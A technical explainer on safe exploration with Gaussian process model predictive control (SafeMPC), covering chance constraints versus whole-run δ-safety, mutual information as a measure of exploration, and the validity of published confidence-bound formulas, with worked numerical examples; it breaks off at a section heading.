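# Safe exploration with Gaussian process model predictive control, and how much information it gathers

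## Controlling a system while learning how it moves

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how a physical system behaves by operating it, while always keeping it within required limits. The problem arises whenever engineers have only a rough model of a machine. The measurements that would improve the model come from untried states and inputs, some of which could wreck the machine. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) says that a flying robot should hover first, then fly slowly enough to stop in front of any obstacle, and fly fast only once it has gathered enough data to do so safely.

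Berkenkamp also distinguishes two reasons why a learning system may behave unsafely. Its designers may have specified the wrong objective, which a perfect model would not fix. Or everybody may agree on what counts as safe, but nobody can tell in advance which actions are safe because the system's dynamics are unknown. The methods described here deal only with the second case. They combine model predictive control (MPC) with a Gaussian process (GP). MPC plans a short sequence of inputs, applies the first, and plans again at the next step. A GP is a statistical model that attaches a standard deviation to every prediction.

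### The system and one planning cycle

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the system has a state x(t), the list of numbers that describes its present condition, and the controller applies an input u(t). The next state is

x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t)).

The prior model h is the part of the dynamics that the designer can write down beforehand, and the model error g is the unknown remainder. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the SafeMPC algorithm, tests it on a simulated inverted pendulum, a 0.15 kg mass balanced on a half-metre rod. The state is the angle and the angular velocity, and the input is a torque. In this test, h is a linear approximation with too small a mass and no friction, so g consists of the effects of the missing mass, the friction and the nonlinearity of the true dynamics.

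The constraints require the state to stay in a set X and the input to stay in a set U. Both sets are polytopes, meaning regions defined by a finite number of linear inequalities. For a car, X could be the highway lane and U the physical limits on acceleration and steering angle.

In each cycle of MPC, the controller measures the current state and uses its model to predict the states that a candidate sequence of inputs would produce over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. An optimiser searches for the sequence with the lowest cost (distance from a target, say) among those whose predicted states lie in X and whose inputs lie in U. The controller applies only the first input of that sequence. One step later, it measures the state again and repeats the calculation with the horizon shifted forward by one step. This repetition corrects for small prediction errors. A large part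 of the method's appeal is that the optimisation includes the constraints explicitly.

But the optimiser checks only *predicted* states. If g is large along the planned path, the car can end up in the ditch even though every predicted state satisfies the constraints. So the controller needs an estimate of g and some idea of how wrong that estimate might be.

### What a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, such that the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Write z = (x, u) for a state and input taken together. The kernel k(z, z′) is the covariance between g(z) and g(z′), and it encodes how far knowledge of g at one point carries over to another. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, which for a single number z reads

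k(z, z′) = s² exp(−(z − z′)² / 2ℓ²).

The signal standard deviation s sets the typical size of g, and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two points must be before the values of g there are nearly uncorrelated. Both are assumptions about g, and the predictions depend on them.

The data are errors of the prior model. After a step from zᵢ the controller subtracts h(zᵢ) from the next state it observed, and the difference yᵢ is a measurement of g(zᵢ) with some noise, whose standard deviation is λ. Given n such measurements, the GP predicts g(z) at any new point with mean and variance

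μₙ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(z).

The vector yₙ holds the n measured errors, kₙ(z) holds the covariances between the new point z and each of the n measured points, Kₙ is the n-by-n matrix of covariances among the measured points, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured errors, with weights that depend on the covariances between z and the measured points. The variance starts at k(z, z), its value before any data, and the second term subtracts the amount by which the measurements reduce it. When the state has several components, Koller and colleagues fit a separate GP to each.

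Two features of these formulas matter later. Far from all data the covariances in kₙ(z) shrink to zero, so the mean returns to zero, the variance returns to k(z, z), and the controller is back to its prior model with full uncertainty about the error. And yₙ does not occur in the formula for the variance. With the kernel fixed, the standard deviation depends on *where* the measurements were and not on what they showed, so a planner can work out in advance how much uncertainty a measurement would remove. (Mutual information, the usual measure of what a set of measurements has taught, relies on the same fact.)

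### A worked example of the conflict

In this example, s = 1, ℓ = 1 and λ = 0.1, and the prior model predicts zero everywhere, so the next state equals g(z). The next state must not exceed 1. The controller has made one measurement, 0.5 at z = 0. It considers an input acceptable if the upper edge, the mean plus two standard deviations, stays below the limit of 1. The number of standard deviations is the confidence scale β, set to 2 here for convenience. The table gives the standard deviation and upper edge at five points, first with one measurement and then after a second, also 0.5, at z = 0.2.

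| z | σ, one measurement | upper edge | σ, two measurements | upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.89 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 1.00 | 2.01 |

The single measurement has barely reduced the model's uncertainty at z = 3. Measuring there would lower the local standard deviation from 1.00 to about 0.10, whereas repeating the measurement at z = 0 would lower the standard deviation there only from 0.10 to 0.07. The input z = 3 is therefore much more informative, but it is unsafe because the plausible next states reach up to 2, twice the limit. Its mean prediction is almost exactly zero, further from the limit than any other in the table, so a controller that used only the mean would rank it the safest of the five inputs.

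Learning and safety conflict because the Gaussian process's predictive standard deviation, σ, measures both how much there is to learn at a point and how uncertain the prediction is there. The most informative measurements are therefore at the points where constraint checks are least reliable.

The table also shows how the controller can explore while staying within the limit. After one measurement, it may go to z = 0.2 but not to z = 0.5. Measuring at 0.2 roughly halves the standard deviation at 0.5 and lowers the upper edge of the interval there to 0.95, just inside the limit. A permitted measurement has thus enlarged the region in which the controller may act. The controller can keep exploring outwards this way, though more slowly than if it could jump straight to z = 3.

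The example covers only one step ahead, which is too short for a moving system. A car can be inside its lane but already going too fast for the next bend. Berkenkamp points out that safe learning therefore needs data that ordinary learning could skip, because before a controller can try a promising manoeuvre, it may have to learn how to recover from it, along trajectories that are of no interest for the task itself.

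### Safe at each step, or safe throughout

A controller that relies on a GP model cannot guarantee safety with certainty, because a Gaussian gives some probability to errors of any size. Any guarantee has to be probabilistic, and there are two quite different ways to state it.

The older way is the chance constraint, which demands at every step t that

Pr(x(t) ∈ X) ≥ p.

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, put this into a form that an optimiser can handle quickly. If the state's distribution is Gaussian and the constraint is a single upper limit, the optimiser only has to keep the predicted mean below the limit by a margin equal to the predicted standard deviation times a factor that depends on p. Their simulation of an underwater vehicle uses a margin of two standard deviations, which allows a 2.28% probability of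 violating each individual constraint.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, the longer sequel to the SafeMPC paper, ask for more. They call a system δ-safe under a controller if

Pr(for all t: the state stays in X and the input stays in U) ≥ 1 − δ.

A chance constraint limits the risk of each step separately, because "for all t" is outside the probability. In δ-safety, "for all t" is inside the probability, so a single number δ covers the entire operation, however long it lasts.

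If a controller runs for 200 steps with an independent 1% risk of violation at each step, the probability of no violation is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 0.13. The chance of at least one violation is therefore about 87%, even though the controller met its 99% chance constraint at every step. With a 2.28% risk per step, the chance of at least one violation would be about 99%.

These figures apply to a controller that uses its whole risk allowance at every step, and a controller that mostly stays well away from its limits uses less. They also assume that violations at different steps are independent. This is a strong assumption because the model error g is one fixed function, and if the GP is wrong about it in some region, it will tend to be wrong again on the next visit. Without independence, a 1% risk at each of 200 steps can give a total risk anywhere from 1%, if all the violations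 fall in the same runs, to 100%. The per-step risk is therefore a poor guide to the risk over the whole run. A designer could keep the total to at most 1% by allowing each step only 0.005%, since the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. But that allowance covers only 200 steps, and a longer run needs a smaller one per step.

SafeMPC avoids the problem of duration by bounding the probability of failure once for the whole run. Koller and colleagues treat the dynamics as deterministic, so chance enters through the noisy measurements the GP learns from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the GP's error bounds hold jointly for every prediction the controller will ever make. If they do, a plan that is safe for every g within the bounds is safe for the true g at every step.

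### From fixed models to SafeMPC

Robust MPC, the oldest of the approaches combined here, takes a known model and a fixed description of how wrong it may be, and plans so that the constraints hold in every case the description allows. It usually also requires that if a feasible plan exists at one time step, one exists at the next. The guarantees are firm, but the controller stays cautious because it never updates its description of the error, however much data it collects. Later work added learning but kept a linear model at the core. Berkenkamp mentions a 2013 scheme by Aswani and colleagues, which requires the disturbances to lie in a polytope that the designer specifies beforehand.

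The idea that a controller should account for its own uncertainty is older still. *Adaptive, Cautious, Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Priors* (Murray-Smith, Sbarbaro and colleagues, 2003) relates its method to dual control, a theory Fel'dbaum began in 1960. High-dimensional integrals long made that theory hard to apply, and a GP makes part of the problem tractable. The expected squared distance between the output and its target equals the squared distance between the *mean* output and the target, plus the variance of the output. A controller that minimises this sum therefore acts cautiously where its model is uncertain. In the paper's simulation, which starts from five data points, the controller had a lower tracking error with the variance term than without it.

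In *Gaussian Process Model Based Predictive Control* (2004), Kocijan, Murray-Smith and colleagues instead set a hard limit on the predicted variance. They simulated a tank in which the controller regulates acidity through the flow of a base, using a model whose data came mainly from below pH 7. Under the limit, the system stayed out of the poorly known region but never quite reached some of its targets. They rightly describe this as trading performance for safety. But their GP was fixed before the controller started, and a controller that avoids every region without data will not collect the data it needs to enter those regions safely. To explore, a controller has to seek out regions where σ is large, as far as the constraints permit.

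Hewing and colleagues sped up the approach, building a GP-based controller for miniature race cars that replans every 20 milliseconds. For their underwater vehicle, they compared a GP-based controller that learned online with a linear MPC that ignored the nonlinear friction. The linear controller broke the limit on pitch angle at both changes of target, and the GP-based one kept to the limit better. This is encouraging, but it is one simulated case. To run fast enough, they treat every predicted state as Gaussian, although a state is no longer Gaussian after it passes through a nonlinear model. They acknowledge that these approximations give up strict guarantees.

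Engineers still use this approach. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies chance constraints to batch processes and runs into the same conflict. When data are scarce and bounds are tight, the constraints become too restrictive, so the scheme converts some of them into penalties in the cost function. It then no longer guarantees that those constraints hold at the desired confidence.

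Koller, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and Krause joined the two lines in 2018. They took a bound on the GP's error that holds over all states and inputs at once from statistical learning theory, and the practice of computing with whole sets of possible states from robust control. They then propagated the error bound through the prediction step by step, including the errors from linearising. Each plan must also end in a safe set, a region where a simple backup controller is known to keep the system within its constraints. Under these conditions they prove δ-safety. The proof requires a limit on how complex g may be and a backup controller that already works somewhere, neither of which planning can supply. Berkenkamp observes that some such prior knowledge is unavoidable, since without any the first input could violate the constraints.

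## Mutual information as a measure of exploration

A controller that never leaves its safe set satisfies every constraint but learns almost nothing about the rest of the state space. Comparing exploration methods therefore requires measuring how much a controller has learned, as well as checking whether it stayed safe. Koller and colleagues score SafeMPC by the mutual information between its measurements and the model error g. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) still uses this score for a recent variant of SafeMPC.

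### Definition and step-by-step form

Mutual information is the difference between two entropies. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and for a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ it equals ½ log det(2πeΣ). The determinant, det, grows with the volume the distribution spreads over.

Let y be the vector of n measured errors. The mutual information between y and g is the entropy of y minus the entropy that y would still have for someone who knew g:

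I(y; g) = H(y) − H(y | g).

Under the GP, y has covariance K + λ²I, where K holds the kernel values between the measured points and λ² is the noise variance. For someone who knows g, only the noise remains uncertain, and its covariance is λ²I. When one entropy is subtracted from the other, the factors 2πe cancel and leave

I(y; g) = ½ log det(I + K/λ²).

Mutual information is symmetric, so this is also the amount by which the measurements reduce the uncertainty about g.

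Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, derive a second form that is easier to interpret. The entropy of n measurements equals the entropy of the first n − 1 plus the entropy of the last one given the others. Given the others, the last measurement is Gaussian with variance σ² + λ², the GP's remaining variance at that point plus the noise. Subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves ½ log(1 + σ²/λ²) as the contribution of the last measurement. The same argument applies to the one before it, and so on back to the first, which gives

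I(y; g) = Σₜ ½ log(1 + σₜ₋₁²(zₜ)/λ²).

Here σₜ₋₁(zₜ) is the GP's standard deviation at the t-th point just before the controller measures there. A measurement adds a lot of information where the model's uncertainty is large compared with the noise. The order of the measurements affects how much information each one adds, but not the total.

### A worked example

With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the first measurement provides ½ log(1 + 1/0.01) = ½ log 101 = 2.31 nats, wherever the controller takes it. The information from a second measurement depends on the prior correlation ρ between the values of g at the two points. After the first measurement, the variance at the second point is 1 − ρ²/1.01. The table lists the distance that gives each correlation under a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1.

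| Correlation ρ | Distance | Variance before second measurement | Second brings | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.15 | 0.990 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.030 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| 1 (same point) | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.34 | 2.65 |

The determinant gives the same totals. For ρ = 0.99 the matrix I + K/λ² has 101 on the diagonal and 99 off it, so its determinant is 400, and ½ log 400 is 3.00.

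Repeating a measurement at the same point adds a little information, because averaging reduces the noise, but each repeat adds less than the last. A hundred measurements at a single point give ½ log 10,001, or 4.61 nats, about as much as two measurements at unrelated points.

The earlier example used the same prior and noise. In it, a controller had measured once at z = 0 and had to keep the next state below 1. The permitted step to z = 0.2 gives 0.89 nats, while the forbidden jump to z = 3 would have given 2.31. The constraint therefore reduced the information the controller could gain at that step by more than half.

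### Diminishing returns and greedy selection

Taking other measurements first never increases the information a measurement adds, a property called submodularity. It follows from the step-by-step form, since extra data can only lower the variance σ² at a point, and the point's contribution falls with it. Until recently, the published proofs assumed finitely many unknowns. *Submodularity of the expected information gain in infinite-dimensional linear inverse problems* (2026) extends the result to unknowns that are whole functions, like g.

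Submodularity matters because finding the best set of measurement points is otherwise impractical. Srinivas and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known. Choosing 20 points out of 100 by trying every combination would take about 10²⁰ evaluations. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the point that brings the most information given those already chosen, needs only 1,810. Since ½ log(1 + σ²/λ²) rises with σ, the greedy choice is the point where the GP's standard deviation is largest, a rule known as maximum-variance sampling.

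The greedy result is always at least a fixed fraction of the best possible one. Suppose the best set of n points would bring a total of OPT, and the greedy rule has reached F so far. Adding all n points of the best set would bring the total to at least OPT, so together they would add at least OPT − F. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them must offer (OPT − F)/n or more. The greedy rule picks a point at least that good, so each step closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to OPT. After n steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of OPT. The greedy set therefore reaches at least 75% of the optimum for two points, 65% for ten, and 1 − 1/e, about 63%, for any number of points.

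In practice the greedy rule usually does much better. In *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) computed the optimum for placing one to five temperature sensors among 16 positions, using a related measure of information. The greedy placements were always within 5% of it. They also show how a designer can check a result afterwards, because the best set of n points cannot provide more than the information already gathered plus the n largest remaining gains.

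### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that any point can be measured at any step, so Koller and colleagues claim near-optimality only for static exploration, where the experimenter can reset the system to any state before each measurement, and only when plans do not have to end in the safe set.

A greedy system that has to travel can collect far less than 63% of the possible information. For example, suppose a vehicle moves along a row of cells whose values are independent of one another, and before each measurement it can stay or move one cell. The cell to its left is unexplored and a dead end. The cell to its right is so well known that measuring there gives almost no information, but ten unexplored cells lie beyond it. With eleven measurements, a vehicle that goes right collects about 23 nats. A greedy vehicle goes left, where the first measurement gives 2.31 nats. It then stays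 there, because repeating the measurement always gives more than going back through known cells, and it finishes with 3.5 nats, about 15% of what was possible.

Krause and colleagues extend the guarantee to sensors whose installation cost varies by location. Their extension does not cover a moving system, because it assigns each location a fixed cost, whereas the effort needed to reach a state depends on where the system currently is.

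Constraints cause a different problem in safe exploration, where measurements can enlarge the permitted region. In the earlier example, measuring at z = 0.2 made z = 0.5 available, but the information gain at 0.2 does not include that benefit. If the permitted region were fixed, maximum-variance sampling with free resets would still gather at least 63% of the information from the best set of measurements *inside that region*.

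### Information capacity

The information capacity γₙ is the largest mutual information that any n measurements could provide. It depends on the kernel, the noise level and the region of states and inputs, but not on what a particular controller has done. SafeMPC uses it mainly in the confidence scale β, which grows with γₙ.

Computing γₙ exactly requires finding the most informative set of n points, but the greedy guarantee also gives an upper bound. Since the greedy set gains at least 63% of the maximum information, γₙ is at most 1.58 times the greedy set's information gain. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a designer can compute this bound before taking any measurements, since it requires only the GP's variances.

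They also bound its growth for common kernels on a bounded region with d dimensions. The table below gives three rates, each without a constant factor. The Matérn kernels have a parameter ν that sets how smooth the functions are. Their rate is a later improvement, which *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) states explicitly.

| Kernel | Upper bound on the growth of γₙ |
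|---|---|
| Linear | d log n |
| Squared exponential | (log n)^(d+1) |
| Matérn | n^(d/(2ν+d)) · (log n)^(2ν/(2ν+d)) |

All of them grow more slowly than n, so the average information per measurement tends to zero. In a bounded region, new points eventually have to lie close to old ones, and the smoother the functions are, the sooner new measurements stop adding much information.

The improvement for Matérn kernels was large. An inverted pendulum has three dimensions, two for the state and one for the input, so with ν = 2.5 the exponent of n fell from 12/17, or about 0.71, to 0.375. Ignoring logarithms, a hundred times as many measurements would multiply the old bound by about 26 and the new one by less than 6. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), which introduced the technique behind the improvement, the new rate is tight up to logarithmic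 factors.

These rates are of very little use for short experiments. With three dimensions and 200 measurements, (log n)⁴ is about 790, nearly four times the number of measurements. For a run of that length, the greedy bound gives a designer a more useful number.

### Other ways to score measurements

In sensor placement, "mutual information" often means a different quantity, the information that values at the visited locations give about values at the *unvisited* ones. Krause and colleagues prefer this quantity because maximum-variance placement pushes sensors towards the borders of a region, where some of the information each sensor could provide is about points outside the region.

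For the GP of the worked example, on the interval from −1 to 1 with length scale 1, a single measurement at the centre gives as much information about g as one at the end, 2.31 nats, because the prior variance is the same everywhere. But measuring at the centre leaves an average variance of 0.26 over the interval, compared with 0.56 after measuring at the end. The score used in safe exploration is the same for both measurements, which is a weakness if the aim is a good model of the whole region.

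The sensor-placement measure favours central points because its greedy rule also depends on how well the remaining unvisited locations predict the candidate. But once every location has a sensor, nothing unvisited is left to learn about and the measure is zero, so it must fall at some point as sensors are added. Krause and colleagues can therefore prove only a slightly weaker guarantee, which requires a fine enough grid of locations. Information about g, by contrast, never falls when measurements are added, as *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise* (2024) proves for noisy measurements of Gaussian quantities.

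Controllers often maximise the sum of the GP's standard deviations instead of mutual information. SafeMPC and the variant by Jagdt and colleagues both do this, although both papers report mutual information as the result. For one measurement of a single quantity, maximising either criterion gives the same point. When the state has several components, the points can differ. Suppose there are two components, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. A point with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 has a sum of 1.01 and provides 2.31 nats, while a point with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.5 has a slightly smaller sum of 1.00 but provides 3.26 nats.

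The sum of standard deviations differs more from mutual information when the noise is unequal across components. In the pendulum test by Jagdt and colleagues, the noise standard deviation is 0.0005 for one component and 0.00005 for the other. A predictive standard deviation of 0.005 adds the same amount to the sum in either component, but it corresponds to 2.31 nats of information in the first and 4.61 in the second. Adding up standard deviations along a planned path also overcounts nearby points, because measuring at one would reduce the uncertainty at the other.

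Prediction error on a test grid measures how close the GP's mean is to the true function. This is what most users care about, but measuring it requires knowing the true function, which is usually possible only in simulation or after a dense survey. Prediction error can also rank methods differently. In *Schur-MI*, Jakkala, O'Kane and Akella (2026) chose between 5 and 100 sensor locations on four maps of underwater terrain. The sensor-placement measure generally gave lower errors than three classical criteria. One of these was D-optimality, which *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026) equates with maximising the expected information gain, the score used in safe exploration. On one map a rival criterion did unexpectedly well, which Jakkala and colleagues attribute to a kernel that did not fit the terrain.

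### What the measure leaves out

Like the GP's variance, mutual information does not depend on the measured values. If the GP predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the measurement is 0.5, the model is probably wrong, but the mutual information is the same as for a measurement of exactly 0. Krause and colleagues conclude from this that when locations are chosen by maximum variance, choosing each one after seeing the previous readings has no advantage over choosing them all beforehand. Safe exploration is different only because the measured values shift the GP's mean, which changes the set of permitted points.

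The score also depends on the kernel and the noise level. The first measurement in the worked example gives 2.31 nats at a noise variance of 0.01, 4.61 at 0.0001 and 0.35 at 1. As the noise goes to zero, the information becomes infinite. The same two measurements, taken 0.5 apart, give a total of 4.62 nats if the length scale is 0.1, 3.89 if it is 1 and 2.85 if it is 5. A length scale that is too short therefore makes exploration look more productive than it was. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same prior, so Jagdt and colleagues are right to use one fixed reference prior for both of the GP models they compare.

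Finally, the measure counts reductions in uncertainty equally, whether or not they matter for the task. Srinivas and colleagues call maximum-variance sampling "wasteful" for finding the maximum of a function, since it also reduces uncertainty where the maximum cannot be. In their test on temperature readings from 46 sensors in a building, two rules that used both predicted values and uncertainty clearly outperformed sampling by variance alone. The objection is weaker for safe control, because a controller may need data about recovery manoeuvres that the task itself never uses. But a method can still raise its score by visiting states that are useful for neither the task nor recovery.

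### What it costs to compute

Computing the determinant of an n-by-n matrix takes a number of operations proportional to n³. A safe controller rarely needs to do this separately, because it already computes the standard deviation σ at each point it visits and, by the step-by-step form, can just add ½ log(1 + σ²/λ²) to a running total. Most of the computation goes into the GP itself. According to Jagdt and colleagues, adding one data point to a full GP takes a number of operations proportional to n². Their replacement describes g with a fixed number M of features, which reduces this to M² however long the controller runs.

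The sensor-placement measure takes much more computation because it involves all candidate locations, not only the chosen ones. A direct evaluation takes on the order of |V|³ operations, where V is the set of candidates, and a planner needs many evaluations. Krause and colleagues reduced the number of evaluations by using diminishing returns. A location's gain can only shrink as more locations are chosen, so the algorithm can skip any location whose earlier gain is below the best current one. In one of their experiments, this cut the number by a factor of six.

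Schur-MI reduces the cost of each evaluation. Jakkala and colleagues measure the information between A and *all* of V, and use a matrix identity, the Schur complement, to write it as

I(A; V) = ½ log [det K_AA / det(K_AA − K_AV K_VV⁻¹ K_VA)].

Each K holds the covariances between the two sets in its subscript. The large matrix K_VV does not depend on A, so the planner inverts it once and reuses the inverse. The remaining determinants are of matrices with only |A| rows, and Jakkala and colleagues say the computation per evaluation grows as |A|³. That figure omits multiplying by the stored inverse, which takes longer as V grows. This may be why the largest measured speedup, with 300 candidates, was 12.7-fold and not in the thousands. Without the stored inverse, the method is slightly slower than the standard one.

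If A is part of V, the formula reduces to the entropy of A and no longer reflects the unvisited locations. Jakkala and colleagues avoid this by choosing A from a copy of V whose points are shifted slightly at random. They leave open how sensitive the results are to the size of the shift.

Schur-MI changes little for SafeMPC, because the measure of exploration used there, ½ log det(I + K/λ²), does not involve the unvisited points. It would help a controller that maximised the sensor-placement measure instead, to avoid favouring borders, and had to evaluate that measure many times in each planning cycle.

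## When the model's error bounds hold

SafeMPC's guarantee rests on one claim about the GP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model error g satisfies

|g(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ β σₙ(z)

for every permitted state and input z, and after every number of measurements n. Here β is the confidence scale.

The claim above is much stronger than the familiar rule that two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases. That rule applies to a single point and averages over functions drawn at random from the GP. The claim is about one fixed g, and a single wrong interval, at any point and any time, counts as a failure.

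### What the claim assumes

The claim requires that g is a weighted sum of kernel functions, g(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ), possibly with infinitely many terms. The RKHS norm of such a function is given by

‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

and the designer must know a number B that is at least as large as ‖g‖. With a squared exponential kernel of signal standard deviation 1, a single kernel-shaped bump of height 1 has norm 1. Functions that change quickly relative to the length scale have larger norms. If g rises from 0 to 1 over one length scale, its norm is at least 1.26, and if it does so over a tenth of a length scale, at least 10. The bound also limits the size of g, because |g(z)| can never exceed B times the signal standard deviation.

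The noise must be sub-Gaussian with a known constant R, meaning that, given everything measured so far, the next noise value ε satisfies E[exp(νε)] ≤ exp(R²ν²/2) for every number ν. Zero-mean noise meets this condition if it is Gaussian with standard deviation R or always stays between −R and R. A sensor with a constant offset violates it, as does one that occasionally returns wildly wrong values. Because R is a single constant, it must be large enough for the noisiest part of the operating region. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a bound that instead weights each measurement by its own noise variance.

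SafeMPC also assumes that the controller has access to the true state when it plans, even though the GP learns from noisy observations. On a real machine, the controller's state information and the GP's training data usually depend on the same sensors. Koller and colleagues suggest starting each plan from a set known to contain the true state. This would protect the plan, but the GP would still learn from measurements paired with slightly wrong inputs.

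Finally, the error bounds require g to have a finite norm under the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call it a mild assumption that the kernel suits g, if this only means that the kernel is flexible enough. But flexibility does not guarantee a finite norm. Many kernels can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, including functions that have no finite norm. Dry friction, which jumps when a joint reverses direction, has no finite norm under any continuous kernel.

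### How noise and the norm set the width

The GP's mean has two sources of error. The GP pulls its estimates towards zero, which shifts the mean at z by at most B σₙ(z). Measurement noise adds an error of at most (N/λ) σₙ(z), where λ is the noise standard deviation the GP assumes and N summarises the noise accumulated so far.

The difficult part is to bound N at all times at once. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, do this with the quantity

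M = exp(N²/2R²) / √det(I + K/λ²).

M starts at 1, is never negative, and its expected next value is never higher than its current value. It behaves like the fortune of a gambler who cannot borrow and whose game is never in his favour. The chance that such a gambler *ever* multiplies his fortune by 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, M stays below 1/δ for ever, and solving for N gives

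β = B + (R/λ) √(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ²)/δ)).

The logarithm of √det(I + K/λ²) is the mutual information between the measurements and g, so the controller can compute β from its own data:

β = B + (R/λ) √(2(I(y; g) + ln(1/δ))).

Whitehouse and colleagues say that a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori already contained an equivalent result, which later work largely overlooked. Fiedler and colleagues print the formula without the square root on the determinant but include it in the next line of their derivation.

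### Why the SafeMPC formula gives a smaller number

Koller and colleagues state a different formula, which they take from a 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues:

β = B + 4λ √(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

The SafeMPC formula for β uses the information capacity γₙ, the most information that any n measurements could provide, rather than the information in the actual data. Suppose B = 1, both noise terms are 0.1, δ = 0.05, and both information terms are 20 nats. The SafeMPC formula then gives β = 2.96, and the formula computed from data gives 7.78. If both noise terms fall to 0.01 and the information stays at 20 nats, the SafeMPC value drops to 1.20 and the other does not change.

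A change of units shows that the SafeMPC formula is wrong here. If an engineer records g in millimetres instead of metres, then g, the GP's standard deviation and the noise all become a thousand times larger, while B, measured with the rescaled kernel, stays the same. The number of standard deviations should therefore stay the same too. It does in the formula computed from data, because only the ratio R/λ appears there, but the noise term in the SafeMPC formula grows a thousandfold.

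The discrepancy goes back to Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, who proved that

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

is sufficient. Their theorem requires the GP to assume a noise variance of 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of measurements, however small the real noise is. With λ close to 1, dividing by λ makes almost no difference, so their result agrees with the formula computed from data apart from the extra 1 and the use of γ. SafeMPC has a factor of 4 where Chowdhury and Gopalan have √2, which only makes it more cautious. But it combines the formula with a GP whose assumed noise variance is λ², and for small λ the theorem does not cover that combination.

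The table shows the effect of the assumed variance. The real noise has R = 0.1, B is 1, δ is 0.05, and all measurements are at one point, where the prior variance is 1. The values of β come from the formula computed from data.

| Assumed noise variance | Measurements | β | σ | Error bound βσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.26 | 0.100 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.707 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.90 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
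| 1 | 100 | 1.33 | 0.100 | 0.13 |

A GP that assumes a lot of noise has a small β but a large σ. Combining the small β from a high-noise setting with the small σ from a low-noise setting gives an interval that is too narrow.

The SafeMPC lemma is false as printed when the noise is small. Suppose g is zero everywhere, B is 1 and λ is 0.01. After one measurement, the formula gives a β of about 1.15. At the measured point, the GP's error divided by its standard deviation is almost exactly a standard Gaussian variable, which exceeds 1.15 in absolute value about 25% of the time, while the lemma allows only 5%. Once λ is above about 0.35, the factor of 4 makes the formula large enough.

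Even Chowdhury and Gopalan make this mistake in their synthetic experiments, where they set the GP's noise variance to R² although their theorem requires slightly more than 1. It is easy to correct because the safety proof in SafeMPC works with any valid β. Correcting it widens the intervals, but they are still far narrower than under the original theory. The 2009 bound by Srinivas and colleagues, √(2B² + 300 γ ln³(n/δ)), would give β of about 1,850 for the 20-nat example after 200 measurements.

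### Whether more data narrows the intervals

New measurements reduce σ but increase β, since β grows with information. Close to the data, σ falls by a much larger factor than β rises. In the table, with an assumed noise variance of 0.01, going from one measurement to a hundred raises β by 15% and divides σ by ten.

Far from all data, σ stays at its prior value, so the interval widens as β grows. With the values used above, β rises from 3.45 before any measurement to 7.78 after 20 nats of information, so the error bound more than doubles at a remote point with a prior standard deviation of 1. The bound is useless there, since B = 1 already implies that |g| is at most 1.

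A controller can avoid the widening by keeping the intersection of all the intervals computed so far. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the intervals hold jointly and so g must lie in every one of them. SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine's settings without trying unsafe ones, takes this intersection, but SafeMPC plans with only the current interval.

At the points a controller measures, Chowdhury and Gopalan's results imply that the average width falls at least as fast as γₙ/√n, up to a constant. This bound tends to zero with a squared exponential kernel. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness 2.5 in the pendulum's three dimensions, the improved rate for γₙ makes the bound shrink as n^(−0.125), ignoring logarithms, so a hundred times as many measurements would reduce it by only 44%. Whitehouse and colleagues obtain a faster rate by adapting the GP's assumed noise variance to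 the smoothness of the kernel, which implies a reduction of about 65% in the same example.

### The experiments used a fixed value of 2

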